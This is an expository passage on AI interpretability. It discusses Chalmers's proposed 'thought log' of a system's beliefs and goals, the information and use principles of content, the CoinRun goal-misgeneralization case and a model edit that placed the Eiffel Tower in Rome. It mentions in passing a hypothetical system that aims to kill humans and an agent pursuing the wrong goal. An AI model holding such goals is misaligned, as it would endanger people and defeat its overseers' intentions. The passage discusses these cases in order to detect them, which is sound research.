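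It is hard to tell a wrong goal from a false belief by looking only at an agent's dispositions. An agent that runs to the end of a level might want to be there, or might want the coin and believe that coins are always there. More information about coins should change its behaviour only in the second case. Designers of a context-dependent goal need to know whether a machine that fetched the wrong liquid had the wrong rule or a false belief about the lakes.

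Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes looking for this distinction inside AI systems. He wants researchers to build a *thought log*, a running list of what a system believes, aims at and considers likely. A chess program's log might show that its goal is to win, and that it gives a credence of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8. Researchers can already identify which concepts are active in a network, but *kill* and *humans* would be active both in a system that aims to kill humans and in one that aims not to. To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers counts even a thermostat as having a goal in an extended sense.

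He draws on two kinds of principle from philosophical theories of content to interpret a system's internal states. A state represents what it correlates with in suitable conditions, according to *information* principles, or what it leads the system to act on, according to *use* principles. Information principles couldn't distinguish the coin from the end of the level in the original CoinRun training, because the two always occurred together. Use principles do better, and the permeable wall in effect tested which of the two the system's states led it to act on.

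Existing methods are far from a thought log. In one experiment, researchers edited a language model so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome and included advice to fly there to see it. But the prompt "Rome has a tower called" still didn't produce "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit was less like a change of belief than it seemed. The method also deals with one fact at a time, and nobody has yet extended it to goals.

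Chalmers says that a theory for interpreting an AI system would need the facts about its computation "plus relevant environmental facts". For example, suppose the duplicate models from 1750 had goals concerning water, and that the liquid in the local lakes determined what their words and goals were about. A log based only on their computations would be the same for both models. To list H2O as one model's target and XYZ as the other's, the log would also need to record where their libraries came from.
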